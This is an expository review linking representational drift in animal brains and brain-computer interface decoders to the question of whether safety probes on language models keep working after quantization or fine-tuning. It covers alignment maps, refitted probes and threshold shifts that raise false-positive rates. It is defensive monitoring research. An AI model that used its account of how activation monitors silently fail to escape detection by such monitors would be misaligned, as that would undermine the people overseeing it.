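The way a code drifts also affects how easily a readout can follow it. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) simulated neurons that each respond most to one direction around a circle. In one version, every neuron's preferred direction shifts a little each day, while in the other, most neurons keep their preference and a few jump to a random new one. They matched the two versions so that a frozen decoder's performance took equally long to fall to near chance.

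After the first day, their adaptive decoder is not given the true direction of the stimulus. It relies on correlations between neurons, since those with similar preferences tend to fire together. Correlations show how far apart the preferences are but not where they lie on the circle, because turning all of them by the same angle would leave every correlation unchanged. The decoder therefore starts from its estimates for the previous day. After a few sudden jumps, most neurons still fit those estimates, and the decoder can use them as reference points to place the rest. After a gradual shift, every estimate is slightly wrong, by an amount that is hard to tell from noise. The adaptive decoder stayed accurate longer than the frozen one in both versions, and longer with jumps than with gradual shifts.

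Real drift seems to be a mixture of jumps and other changes. Micou and O'Leary attributed 73.6% of the tuning changes in Driscoll's recordings to jumps, compared with 57.8% in a set of recordings from visual cortex, where drift is slower. Each figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference between the areas could be due to chance. Micou and O'Leary present the decoder as a best case for what any brain circuit could achieve, so its success doesn't show that the brain uses a similar method.

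Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, argue that much of the observed drift may come from changes in excitability, or how easily a neuron fires, rather than changes in connections. In their simulated network, each neuron has a fixed coding angle, which is the direction in which its firing pushes the network's output. Neurons that have similar roles inhibit one another. If one becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and they begin to respond to inputs it used to handle. Their measured tuning shifts towards that of the quieter neuron, but the output hardly changes because their coding angles and the weights with which other areas read them stay the same.

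They tested this idea in a network of 2,592 neurons that encoded small images. A decoder trained on 5% of the neurons on one simulated day did much worse on later days, even though the network's own readout remained accurate. The decoder had learned that day's responses, which the neurons' excitability had distorted. Training a decoder on many days recovered much of the lost performance. In the theory, the fixed coding angle also limits how far tuning can shift. Haimerl and Machens found such a limit in published data from motor cortex. They accept that large shifts would require changes in connections, and some neurons in Driscoll's maze experiment did switch from responding in one stretch of the maze to responding in another.

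A decoder fitted on one day can fail under all of these theories, so its failure is weak evidence for any of them. A decoder fitted over many days is more informative. It should last as long as the recording if drift avoids the readout's directions or comes only from changes in excitability, but no fixed decoder can keep working if the code eventually changes completely. Rule and colleagues' fixed decoder worked with a small loss of performance over at most 15 days, which is too short to distinguish these possibilities, but they expect the parietal code to change entirely over months.

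### How much of the drift is real

When several teams first reported drift, many neuroscientists blamed the equipment. An electrode that slips slightly starts to record different cells, which looks just like the same cells changing their code. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting on drift at the Janelia Research Campus, where about 100 researchers voted on possible explanations. At the start, five thought drift was largely a measurement artefact or the product of weak statistics. By the end, nobody definitely thought so. Imaging makes slippage easier to detect, though researchers can still mistake one cell for another. Driscoll and colleagues found small changes even between the two halves of a single session, where they did not need to match cells across days.

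A harder problem is that the animal's behaviour may change slightly between recordings. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, used public recordings of mice that watched the same 30-second film clip in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses in the visual cortex were less alike between blocks than within them. The largest drops in similarity came from mice whose pupils had changed most in size, a sign of a change in arousal, while mice whose behaviour stayed steady showed little drift. Arousal seemed to add its own signal to the neurons' activity, so an analysis that considers only the film will mistake that signal for a change in how the brain encodes the film.

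These recordings lasted hours, but other studies found changes over weeks that arousal didn't explain. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) showed mice striped patterns and films. Many neurons responded consistently to the stripes while their responses to the films drifted, and neither eye movements nor arousal accounted for the difference. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) found that even the stripe angle a neuron prefers drifts, whether or not the mouse is running or aroused. The preferred angle is a good test because arousal doesn't affect it, and noisier recordings make its measurement less precise without biasing it. The two studies disagree about how stable responses to stripes are, but both make it hard to attribute all the drift to arousal.

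Eye movements remain a possible cause of drift in other experiments. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had 14 people look freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more a person's gaze on the same picture differed. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at less and fed the results to an artificial vision network with fixed weights. The network's activations drifted in every layer they examined. They didn't record brain activity, so the study shows that shifts in gaze could produce apparent drift in the brain, but not how much of it they do produce.

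The amount of drift also depends on what is being measured. In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features differently*, Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on recordings from mice watching a film, then applied them to a session 90 minutes later. Performance fell by about half overall, but the loss was five to six times greater for fast local motion than for background scenery. Arousal may explain part of the loss, since the recordings come from the same public collection that Sadeh and Clopath used. Drift also varies by brain area. The Transmitter reports strong drift in the hippocampus and parietal cortex, little in rat motor cortex, and hardly any in monkey neurons that respond to faces, over periods of up to a year. David Leopold, a neuroscientist who attended the Janelia meeting, objects that using one name for all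 of this makes people who study different processes talk past each other.

The evidence that the code in parietal cortex really changes is fairly strong. Driscoll and colleagues accounted for running and position in their models, and found that activity differed much less between trials with similar and dissimilar behaviour than between distant days. But they couldn't rule out that the neurons were stably encoding some unmeasured variable.

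### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

The frozen decoder alone could not show whether the mouse's parietal cortex had lost the information or only changed how it represented it. But the mouse kept choosing correctly in the maze and needed parietal cortex to do so, which suggests that the area still carried usable information. Safety training is meant to change behaviour, so we lack this kind of evidence when testing whether the training removed a capability.

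The comparison works better for the ability to recognize harmful requests, which a model needs to refuse selectively. If an old harmfulness probe fails on a model that still refuses selectively, the ability has more likely been relocated than removed, much as in the mice. The same reasoning applies to routine updates that don't change the relevant behaviour.

The theory of error-driven readout suggests why a model's later layers might fail to follow a code that has moved. Refusal training doesn't reward the model for writing out the toxin procedure. If the procedure's code shifted as a side effect of other changes, nothing in that training would adjust the later layers to read the new code. Like a mouse that had stopped practising, the model might lose access to a procedure it still stored. The brain studies can't show whether this happens in language models.

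Measurement is much easier in a model than in a brain. A model's units keep their places in the network through fine-tuning, so there are no slipped electrodes or units mismatched between recordings, and a researcher can record every unit instead of a hundred or so. The researcher can also keep a copy of the old model and run it beside the new one, whereas a mouse's brain can't be restored to an earlier state. Activation patching, which copies activations from the old model into the new one, can then test whether the new model's later layers still respond to the old code.

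Similar versions of some of these confounds affect comparisons between two models. If the models write different answers, their activations will differ partly because they are processing different text, much as a mouse's brain activity differs when it runs differently. A new system prompt (standing instructions before the user's message) could also shift the activations without any change to the weights, like the altered gaze in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. To avoid both problems, a researcher has to give the two models exactly the same text.

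Micou and O'Leary suggest that later layers might correct drift more easily if training concentrated its changes on fewer weights, instead of spreading them widely as gradient descent tends to. Their adaptive decoder had to infer drift from correlations because it wasn't given the stimulus. An outside researcher with both models can pair their activations prompt by prompt, and so doesn't need the changes to be concentrated. Engineers who build brain implants rarely have such exact pairs, so they have had to find other ways to realign an old decoder with new recordings.

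## Aligning a decoder across recording sessions

A brain-computer interface lets a paralysed person control a cursor or a robotic arm by imagining a movement. Surgeons implant a grid of electrodes, often 96, in a brain area involved in movement, and a decoder converts the recorded activity into a direction or speed. Engineers fit the decoder on one day (day 0), while the person imagines movements the engineers have chosen.

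The decoder then becomes less accurate, mainly because the electrodes stop picking up the same neurons. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) suggests this may happen because the electrodes move slightly, the surrounding tissue changes, or neurons fall silent or become active. The turnover can take days or only a few hours. Neurons may also change their tuning, as they did in the mouse maze. Engineers can refit the decoder, but the user has to stop, repeat the training task and get used to the new version. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) adds that people with degenerative diseases may eventually be unable to do the training task. Engineers can instead keep the old decoder and use an alignment map to convert each day's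 recordings into day-0 coordinates.

### Matching two sessions step by step

Gallego, Perich and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020). They trained six monkeys to move a handle from a central position to one of several surrounding targets, usually eight, and recorded from three brain areas for up to two years. They assumed that the hundred or so neurons they recorded were a small sample of a huge population whose activity follows a few shared patterns. If those patterns stay the same, the patterns measured from two samples of neurons differ only by a linear transformation.

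The procedure begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activity varies most. For each day, the researchers put the firing rates in a matrix X, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, and kept the top m directions as the columns of a matrix P:

L = PᵀX

For primary motor cortex they used m = 10, so L describes each moment with 10 numbers. These numbers can't yet be compared across days. *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (Dabagia, Kording and Dyer, 2022) explains that a small change in a few neurons can reorder the components even when the information is the same.

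Next, the researchers paired the moments by taking equal numbers of reaches to each target on both days, cutting them to the same length and sorting them by target. Each column of L then refers to the same stage of a reach to the same target on day A and day B.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses these pairs to find a weighted sum of day A's signals and a weighted sum of day B's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has m pairs. The calculation takes two steps:

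L_Aᵀ = Q_A R_A and L_Bᵀ = Q_B R_B

Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U S Vᵀ

The first step rescales each day's signals so they are uncorrelated and equally large. The second step finds the rotations, U and V, that best match the two rescaled sets. The diagonal of S contains the canonical correlations, which range from 0 for unrelated signals to 1 for a perfect match.

The last step converts day B's signals into day A's coordinates:

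aligned L_Bᵀ = L_Bᵀ · R_B⁻¹ V Uᵀ R_A

The matrices after L_Bᵀ, from left to right, remove day B's scaling, rotate the signals to match day A, and restore day A's scaling. The old decoder then takes the result as input, with its weights unchanged.

### Results over months and years

In one monkey's motor cortex, the correlations between days averaged 93% of those between two sets of trials from a single day with alignment, and 38% without it. With alignment, a decoder fitted on one day could predict hand velocity on another almost as well as a decoder fitted on that day, even when the days were up to two years apart. Gallego and colleagues also used activity in premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, to predict which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. In one example, a classifier was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained on. On a different day, it was right 54%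 of the time with alignment and 23% without, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Bashford and colleagues applied the method to two people with paralysis who imagined moving an arm to follow a cursor. They recorded from parietal cortex on 143 days spread over 1,106 days for one participant, and on 73 days spread over 871 days for the other. They trained a classifier on each day's recordings and tested it on the recordings from all the other days.

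| Recording site | Guessing | Old classifier, raw activity | Old classifier, aligned activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1, Brodmann area 5 | 25% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Participant 1, anterior intraparietal area | 25% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Participant 2, junction of two parietal grooves | 12.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% |

With alignment, accuracy hardly depended on how far apart the two days were. PCA without CCA was no better than the raw activity, so the improvement came from matching the sessions. The accuracies may be somewhat too high, because Bashford and colleagues fitted each map on the same trials they then classified. One participant had only 20 trials on some days, which is few for a map with 100 weights.

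The monkey results also don't show that the motor cortex changed its code. Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change at their electrodes to turnover in the neurons they recorded. The code may therefore have stayed in place while the map corrected for a change in which neurons were sampled. To address this, Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022) recorded single neurons continuously in motor cortex and striatum and found that their activity was stable over the long term (*Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*).

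### Rigid and flexible maps

CCA can undo any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections. With paired moments as the rows of X_A and X_B, it finds the matrix O that minimizes

‖X_A − X_B O‖² subject to OᵀO = I

The constraint keeps all distances and angles between activity patterns the same. The solution is O = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition X_Bᵀ X_A = U Σ Vᵀ. If one pattern of activity becomes half as strong as the others, CCA can restore it, but Procrustes alignment leaves it weak. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* loosens the constraint slightly by also letting the map shift all the activity or rescale it uniformly. The map was fitted only to the average activity for each gesture, then applied to every trial.

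Both methods need pairs, which limits their use in daily life, where people don't repeat neatly timed movements. *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Stable Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2018) points out that CCA amounts to a supervised calibration, since someone has to know which movement each trial contains. Adversarial aligners avoid this by matching the overall distribution of activity. One network, the generator, transforms the new recordings, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the results from real day-0 recordings. Training improves both networks until the discriminator can no longer separate the two sets of recordings well. A version called Cycle-GAN adds a second generator that converts the transformed recordings back and penalizes differences from the originals, which pushes the map towards being one-to-one.

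Ma and colleagues compared Cycle-GAN with an earlier adversarial method, ADAN, and with a Procrustes method that needs no paired trials but relies on some electrodes staying stable. They used recordings from six monkeys and five tasks, each spanning about 30 to 100 days. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in movement or muscle activity that the decoder predicts. A decoder tested on the day it was fitted had an R² of about 0.72. The table gives the drop in R² one day later, compared with a decoder refitted that day. The last column uses recordings from a single monkey that were not cut into trials.

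| Method | Loss of R², task periods only | Loss of R², continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-GAN | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ADAN | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Procrustes | 0.11 | 0.18 |

All three methods lost more accuracy as the days went by. The adversarial methods are attractive for controlling a cursor, and about 20 to 40 trials were enough to train them, but they are riskier as evidence about what a brain still encodes. In one monkey, an electrode that had picked up clear activity on day 0 recorded none on day 95. Both adversarial aligners filled in the missing activity, and the result matched day 0 for every direction of force. At another electrode, new activity had appeared by day 95, and the aligners suppressed it. They could do this because the other electrodes still carried information about the movement, but anyone who looked only at the aligned signal from the first electrode would have thought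 that its neuron was still there. Dabagia and colleagues warn more generally that a powerful aligner that overfits will weaken real differences between two recordings to make them match.

Matching distributions can also pair the wrong clusters. In the two-class example, half the requests cluster around +1 and half around −1, so the distribution looks the same when flipped. An aligner fitted only to the distribution could therefore map harmful requests onto harmless ones, a mistake that paired inputs rule out. After such a mistake, the old probe would be right 16% of the time.

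### Alignment between different animals

A good alignment does not show that one particular code has survived, because recordings from two animals can also be aligned well, even though the animals have no neurons in common and learned the task separately. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) used CCA to align motor cortex recordings from three monkeys doing the same reaching task, in 126 pairs of sessions. The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from one monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted another's hand movements almost as well as one trained on the second monkey. The method also worked while the monkeys were only planning a reach and, less well, between mice pulling a joystick.

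Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023), in *From monkeys to humans*, transferred a decoder of muscle activity from a monkey to a paralysed man who was attempting similar wrist movements. The man's brain had never contained the monkey's code, but the two had in common a task with eight directions, a similar sequence in time, and perhaps similar circuits for producing it.

*Transformations of the spatial activity manifold convey aversive information in CA3* (Miguel-López, Nikbahkt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that two codes can align while sharing little. The researchers had recorded from mice running on a looped belt, where neural activity traces a ring as the animal completes a lap. In simulated data, a twisted ring aligned with a spiral about as well as two similar rings aligned with each other, although the twisted ring and the spiral differed in complicated, nonlinear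 ways. Alignment failed when one code was a double ring, which represents a different task, or was swamped by noise. The researchers conclude that successful alignment in their task shows only that both sessions encoded position accurately in some ring-like form.

Alignment still isn't automatic for any two systems that behave alike. Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of artificial networks to produce the same reaches, and added a penalty to one of each pair:

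loss = reaching error + α · (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²)

Here c₁ to c₄ are the four largest canonical correlations with the other network. As the researchers increased α, the correlations fell while the reaches stayed nearly the same. They also found that recordings from two monkeys doing the same task aligned better than earlier recordings from single monkeys doing two related tasks. A high correlation is therefore evidence about how a system solves a task, but it doesn't show that the solution came from the earlier session.

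### Controls for the map

The simplest protection against overfitting is to use different data for each step. In one analysis, Safaie and colleagues split an animal's trials into three sets, one to fit the map, one to train the decoder and one to test it. Accuracy between animals barely fell, so overfitting is unlikely to explain their result. A stricter test would leave out whole conditions, for example by fitting the map on six reach directions and testing it on the other two. A map that had only learned to move six clusters into place would probably not put the remaining two in the right positions.

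Shuffling shows how much agreement the map can create by itself. Safaie and colleagues shuffled the targets and took random stretches of the recording, and found much lower correlations. Miguel-López and colleagues shifted each session's activity in time by a random amount, so that it kept its natural rhythm but no longer lined up with the mouse's position. The aligned decoder then did about as badly as one trained on shuffled positions. These controls rule out a map so flexible that it can align anything, but not two separately learned codes for the same task, since shuffling also destroys the match between those codes.

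Gallego and colleagues used artificial data to test whether CCA was too powerful. They multiplied the activity in each trial by a cosine wave, which preserved many properties of individual neurons but changed how the population's activity unfolded. The correlations fell, and the old decoder did poorly even after alignment. They also simulated neurons that responded only to the hand's direction and speed, and these aligned less well than the real ones. They concede that if the brain's own activity had changed linearly between two days, CCA would remove that change along with the effects of recording different neurons.

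Another check is to restrict the map. Safaie and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Procrustes alignment and got similar results, so they didn't need CCA's ability to stretch and shrink directions. An experimenter can start with rotations, then allow all linear maps, then nonlinear ones, and see when the old decoder starts to work. The more flexible the map has to be, the more likely it is that the map itself is doing the decoding.

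### The same test in a network

To apply this to a fine-tuned model, a researcher would run the old and new models on the same neutral prompts, such as recipes and questions about history, and record the activations h_old and h_new at one layer. With the averages subtracted, the researcher fits a map A that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖h_old(xᵢ) − A h_new(xᵢ)‖²

over the neutral prompts xᵢ. The old harmfulness probe, with weights w and constant b, then scores new harmful and harmless requests as

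w · A h_new(x) + b

The neutral prompts are important because the realigned probe is itself a linear probe on the new model, with score (Aᵀw) · h_new(x) + b. If A can be any matrix, least squares gives exactly the weights that best predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. Fitting the map on harmful requests would therefore train a new probe, with the old probe's scores as its labels. Fitting it on neutral prompts instead estimates how the coordinates changed using text unrelated to harm. Limiting A to rotations and reflections also helps, because every direction then constrains the map, so it can't be fitted to the probe's direction alone.

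The two-class example shows what the test can detect. Suppose fine-tuning rotates all the activations by 90 degrees. The scatter among neutral prompts rotates too, so the map can learn the rotation from them and undo it, and the old probe's accuracy rises from 50% back to 84%. Now suppose fine-tuning moves only the difference between harmful and harmless requests to a new axis and leaves the scatter where it was. The neutral prompts' activations don't rotate, so the map can't correct for the change and the old probe stays at 50%. A refitted probe would score 84% in both cases.

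Alignment also requires enough neutral prompts. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) warns that CCA finds spurious correlations when data are scarce or noisy. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, CCA on 1,000 prompts can find perfect correlations even between unrelated activations, because it has more free weights than prompts. Researchers often reduce the dimensions with PCA first, but this could discard the direction of interest if neutral prompts hardly vary along it. The researcher should check the map on held-out neutral prompts and on a probe for a property that fine-tuning had no reason to change, such as the language of the prompt.

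If the frozen probe fails and the realigned one works, the information is still available, and its code has moved with the rest of the model's coordinates. This is good evidence of relocation unless the map works equally well from a model that never had the information. The cross-animal results make this comparison essential, so the researcher should also fit the same kind of map from a never-trained reference model to the old model, using the same neutral prompts.

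A failure of the realigned probe is harder to interpret. If the map does badly on held-out neutral prompts, the test provides no evidence about harmfulness. If the map does well on them and a refitted probe works where the realigned one fails, the information is present but its code has moved separately from the rest of the representation, as in the second case above. If the refitted probe also fails, fine-tuning may have removed the information or put it in a form that no linear probe can read, such as the XOR code.

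## Old, refitted and realigned probes on updated language models

Developers often update a model after training probes on it, to make it cheaper to run or to adapt it to a new use. Retraining the probes takes labelled examples, so developers may want to keep the old ones. Duan tested how well frozen probes worked after each of twelve common updates, then tried refitting and realigning those that had got worse.

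### Twelve updates and four probes

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to make four distinctions. One probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, another separates text with personal information from text without it, and a third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in artificial prompts. The fourth separates dangerous questions from safe ones in XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Duan calls this last probe a refusal-compliance monitor, but its labels describe the prompt rather than the model's response, so it tests what the model recognizes, as the other three do.

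Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the correction has far fewer adjustable numbers than W. Duan trained three corrections, one each for following general instructions, refusing harmful requests and rewriting text to remove personal information. Each counted as two updates because Duan ran it both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, applied the safety training to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

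Duan trained five probes per distinction at each of six layers, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, then ran them unchanged on the updated models. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, distinction, update, layer and probe. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
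|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations nearly the same too. Merged and separate LoRA gave almost identical results, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the model was run.

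The four probes also differed a great deal. These figures pool all the updates, including the harmless quantizations:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| XSTest (refusal-compliance) | 0.99 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

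AUC exaggerates the gap between the top and bottom rows, because it squeezes differences together near 1. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

On this scale, the typical personal-information probe lost about 31% of its separation and the typical XSTest probe about 8%. These losses differ by a factor of about 4, while the median changes in AUC differ by a factor of 17.

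Duan suggests that personal information is a fine-grained property that the model may encode along directions with little variation, which training easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tunes also directly retrained how the model handles text containing personal information. Safety training did most of the damage to the harmful-request probe, which lost only about 0.017 after the privacy fine-tune, but it hardly affected the XSTest probe. Retraining a behaviour therefore doesn't always damage a probe for the distinction behind it.

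### Refitting and realigning the failed probes

In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model with the same kind of labels. The median refitted probe recovered 98% of the AUC that the frozen one had lost.

Duan also realigned the old probes, using unlabelled prompts to fit an alignment map for each combination of model, update and layer. In 105 of the 216 combinations, the old probe had not lost enough performance to need repair. Realignment succeeded in all the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the success depended on matching the original and updated models' activations prompt by prompt.

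But the rule for success was lenient. A repair passed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 could pass at 0.71. In the main experiment, 43% of the LoRA cases had big drops but fewer than 14% of all LoRA cases fell below 0.70, so about two thirds of the probes with big drops were already above 0.70 before any repair.

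The recovered scores are better evidence than the count of 111. The AUC of the personal-information probes had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. For harmful requests, the realigned probes reached 0.954–0.958, slightly above the original 0.951. These scores suggest the signal had moved with the rest of the model's coordinates.

Two gaps weaken that conclusion. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that Duan doesn't say how the map was fitted, so we can't rule out that it acted as a newly trained probe. Duan also had no never-trained reference model, so we don't know how well the same procedure would work on a model that had learned the distinction separately.

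*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* provides independent evidence that fine-tuning moves many directions together. It measured how far distillation rotated the safety direction and 38 control directions, which came from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most of the controls rotated by similar amounts. A map fitted on ordinary text can undo this kind of general rotation.

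The paper also found that rotation does less damage to frozen probes than its angle suggests. The probes kept 88–98% of the separation available in the distilled models, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the cosines of the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect a probe's score because they are perpendicular to its weights.

### The same AUC with a different false-positive rate

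A probe in use flags a prompt when its score exceeds a threshold, but AUC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then froze the probes and thresholds and tested them on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the test for two of the updates on a second set of prompts.

Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version produced the largest change. The share of harmless prompts it flagged, called the false-positive rate, rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. No AUC in the 18 tests changed by more. All of these probes still counted as good by Duan's criteria.

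To see how this can happen, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean harmless score. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. As in the two-class example, the shift leaves the AUC unchanged. Stretching all the scores away from the harmless mean by a factor of 2.26 has the same effect. The threshold is far out in the tail, so a small shift greatly changes the number of prompts above it.

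Shire and Kim checked whether changes in the mean and spread explain what happened in real models. They took the old scores of harmless prompts, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many crossed the threshold:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The full calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in the false-positive rate in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73% for a shift alone. The researchers had set the criteria for this test before they had any scores from these updates. Many of the 63 rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed substantially, the full calculation was accurate in 17 and the shift alone in nine.

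The threshold can also become too strict. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. The probe's AUC barely changed, so it still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before, but more harmful prompts now scored below the old threshold. An auditor who looked only at the number of flags might wrongly conclude that the new model had become much worse at recognizing harmful requests.

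The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that started from a base model. It doubled in two of nine tests of updates that produced or revised chat models, and fell by more than half in one. We can't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because the first group of tests used raw text and most of the second used chat-formatted prompts.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one base model themselves. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The safety fine-tunes seemed to push harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but this is Shire and Kim's interpretation, and they trained each version only once. More training didn't make the problem worse, as the largest errors came at 25 steps rather than 100 or 400.

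Resetting the threshold is a simple repair. Using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine base-model tests. Realignment was much less reliable when they tried it on those nine tests, the nine chat-model tests and nine of their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. The realigned probes kept a good AUC throughout. Duan's 111 repairs may therefore have restored the ranking of prompts without making the monitors usable at their old thresholds.

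The median loss in AUC after fine-tuning differed between the two studies, at about 0.009 for Shire and Kim and 0.037 for Duan's separate LoRA updates. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference, since the studies used different models, data and training. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Shire and Kim reported the layer where each probe worked best before the update, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. At other layers in Shire and Kim's data, AUC fell by as much as 0.106. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also chose layers by performance and found small losses.

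### What fine-tuning changes

How fine-tuning affects a representation depends partly on the training method. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on mathematics or programming in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when an automatic check finds them correct.

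They then looked at seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, and compared the distance between the average activations of positive and negative examples before and after training:

ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before

Supervised fine-tuning pushed the ratio below 1 for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left most of the distances nearly unchanged. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions reduced the compression. In one model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. Supervised fine-tuning also changed behaviour more, shifting scores on tests of safety, honesty and related traits by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Across models and checkpoints, the change in the refusal distance had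 a correlation of 0.81 with the change in refusal behaviour.

The ratio measures only the distance between the two averages, so it can miss rotation and changes in scatter. If the line between the averages turns by 90 degrees but keeps its length, the ratio is still 1 and a frozen probe fails. If the distance and the scatter shrink by the same factor, the ratio falls but a refitted probe works as well as before. If only the distance shrinks, a refitted probe does modestly worse. In the two-class example, a ratio of 0.87 would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89.

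Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that a concept's direction can rotate a long way in a model trained with reinforcement learning. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions was roughly 63 degrees from the original (a cosine of about 0.45). Probes refitted after training still had a perfect AUC, but a classifier using only the words also reached 0.99, so the distinction was very easy to recover. Nabi also used a public checkpoint instead of training one, which makes it hard to attribute the rotation to reinforcement learning alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a preliminary test of other reinforcement-learning checkpoints that found almost no movement, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new activations.

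Researchers can follow many directions at once with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They can keep this dictionary fixed during fine-tuning, as they would freeze a probe. Any change in its output must then come from the model, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains.

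In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The dictionaries described the chat models' activations only 7–9% worse, so most of the old directions were still useful. But on the 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, the two models shared only 10–50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the directions remain but the model uses them for different inputs.

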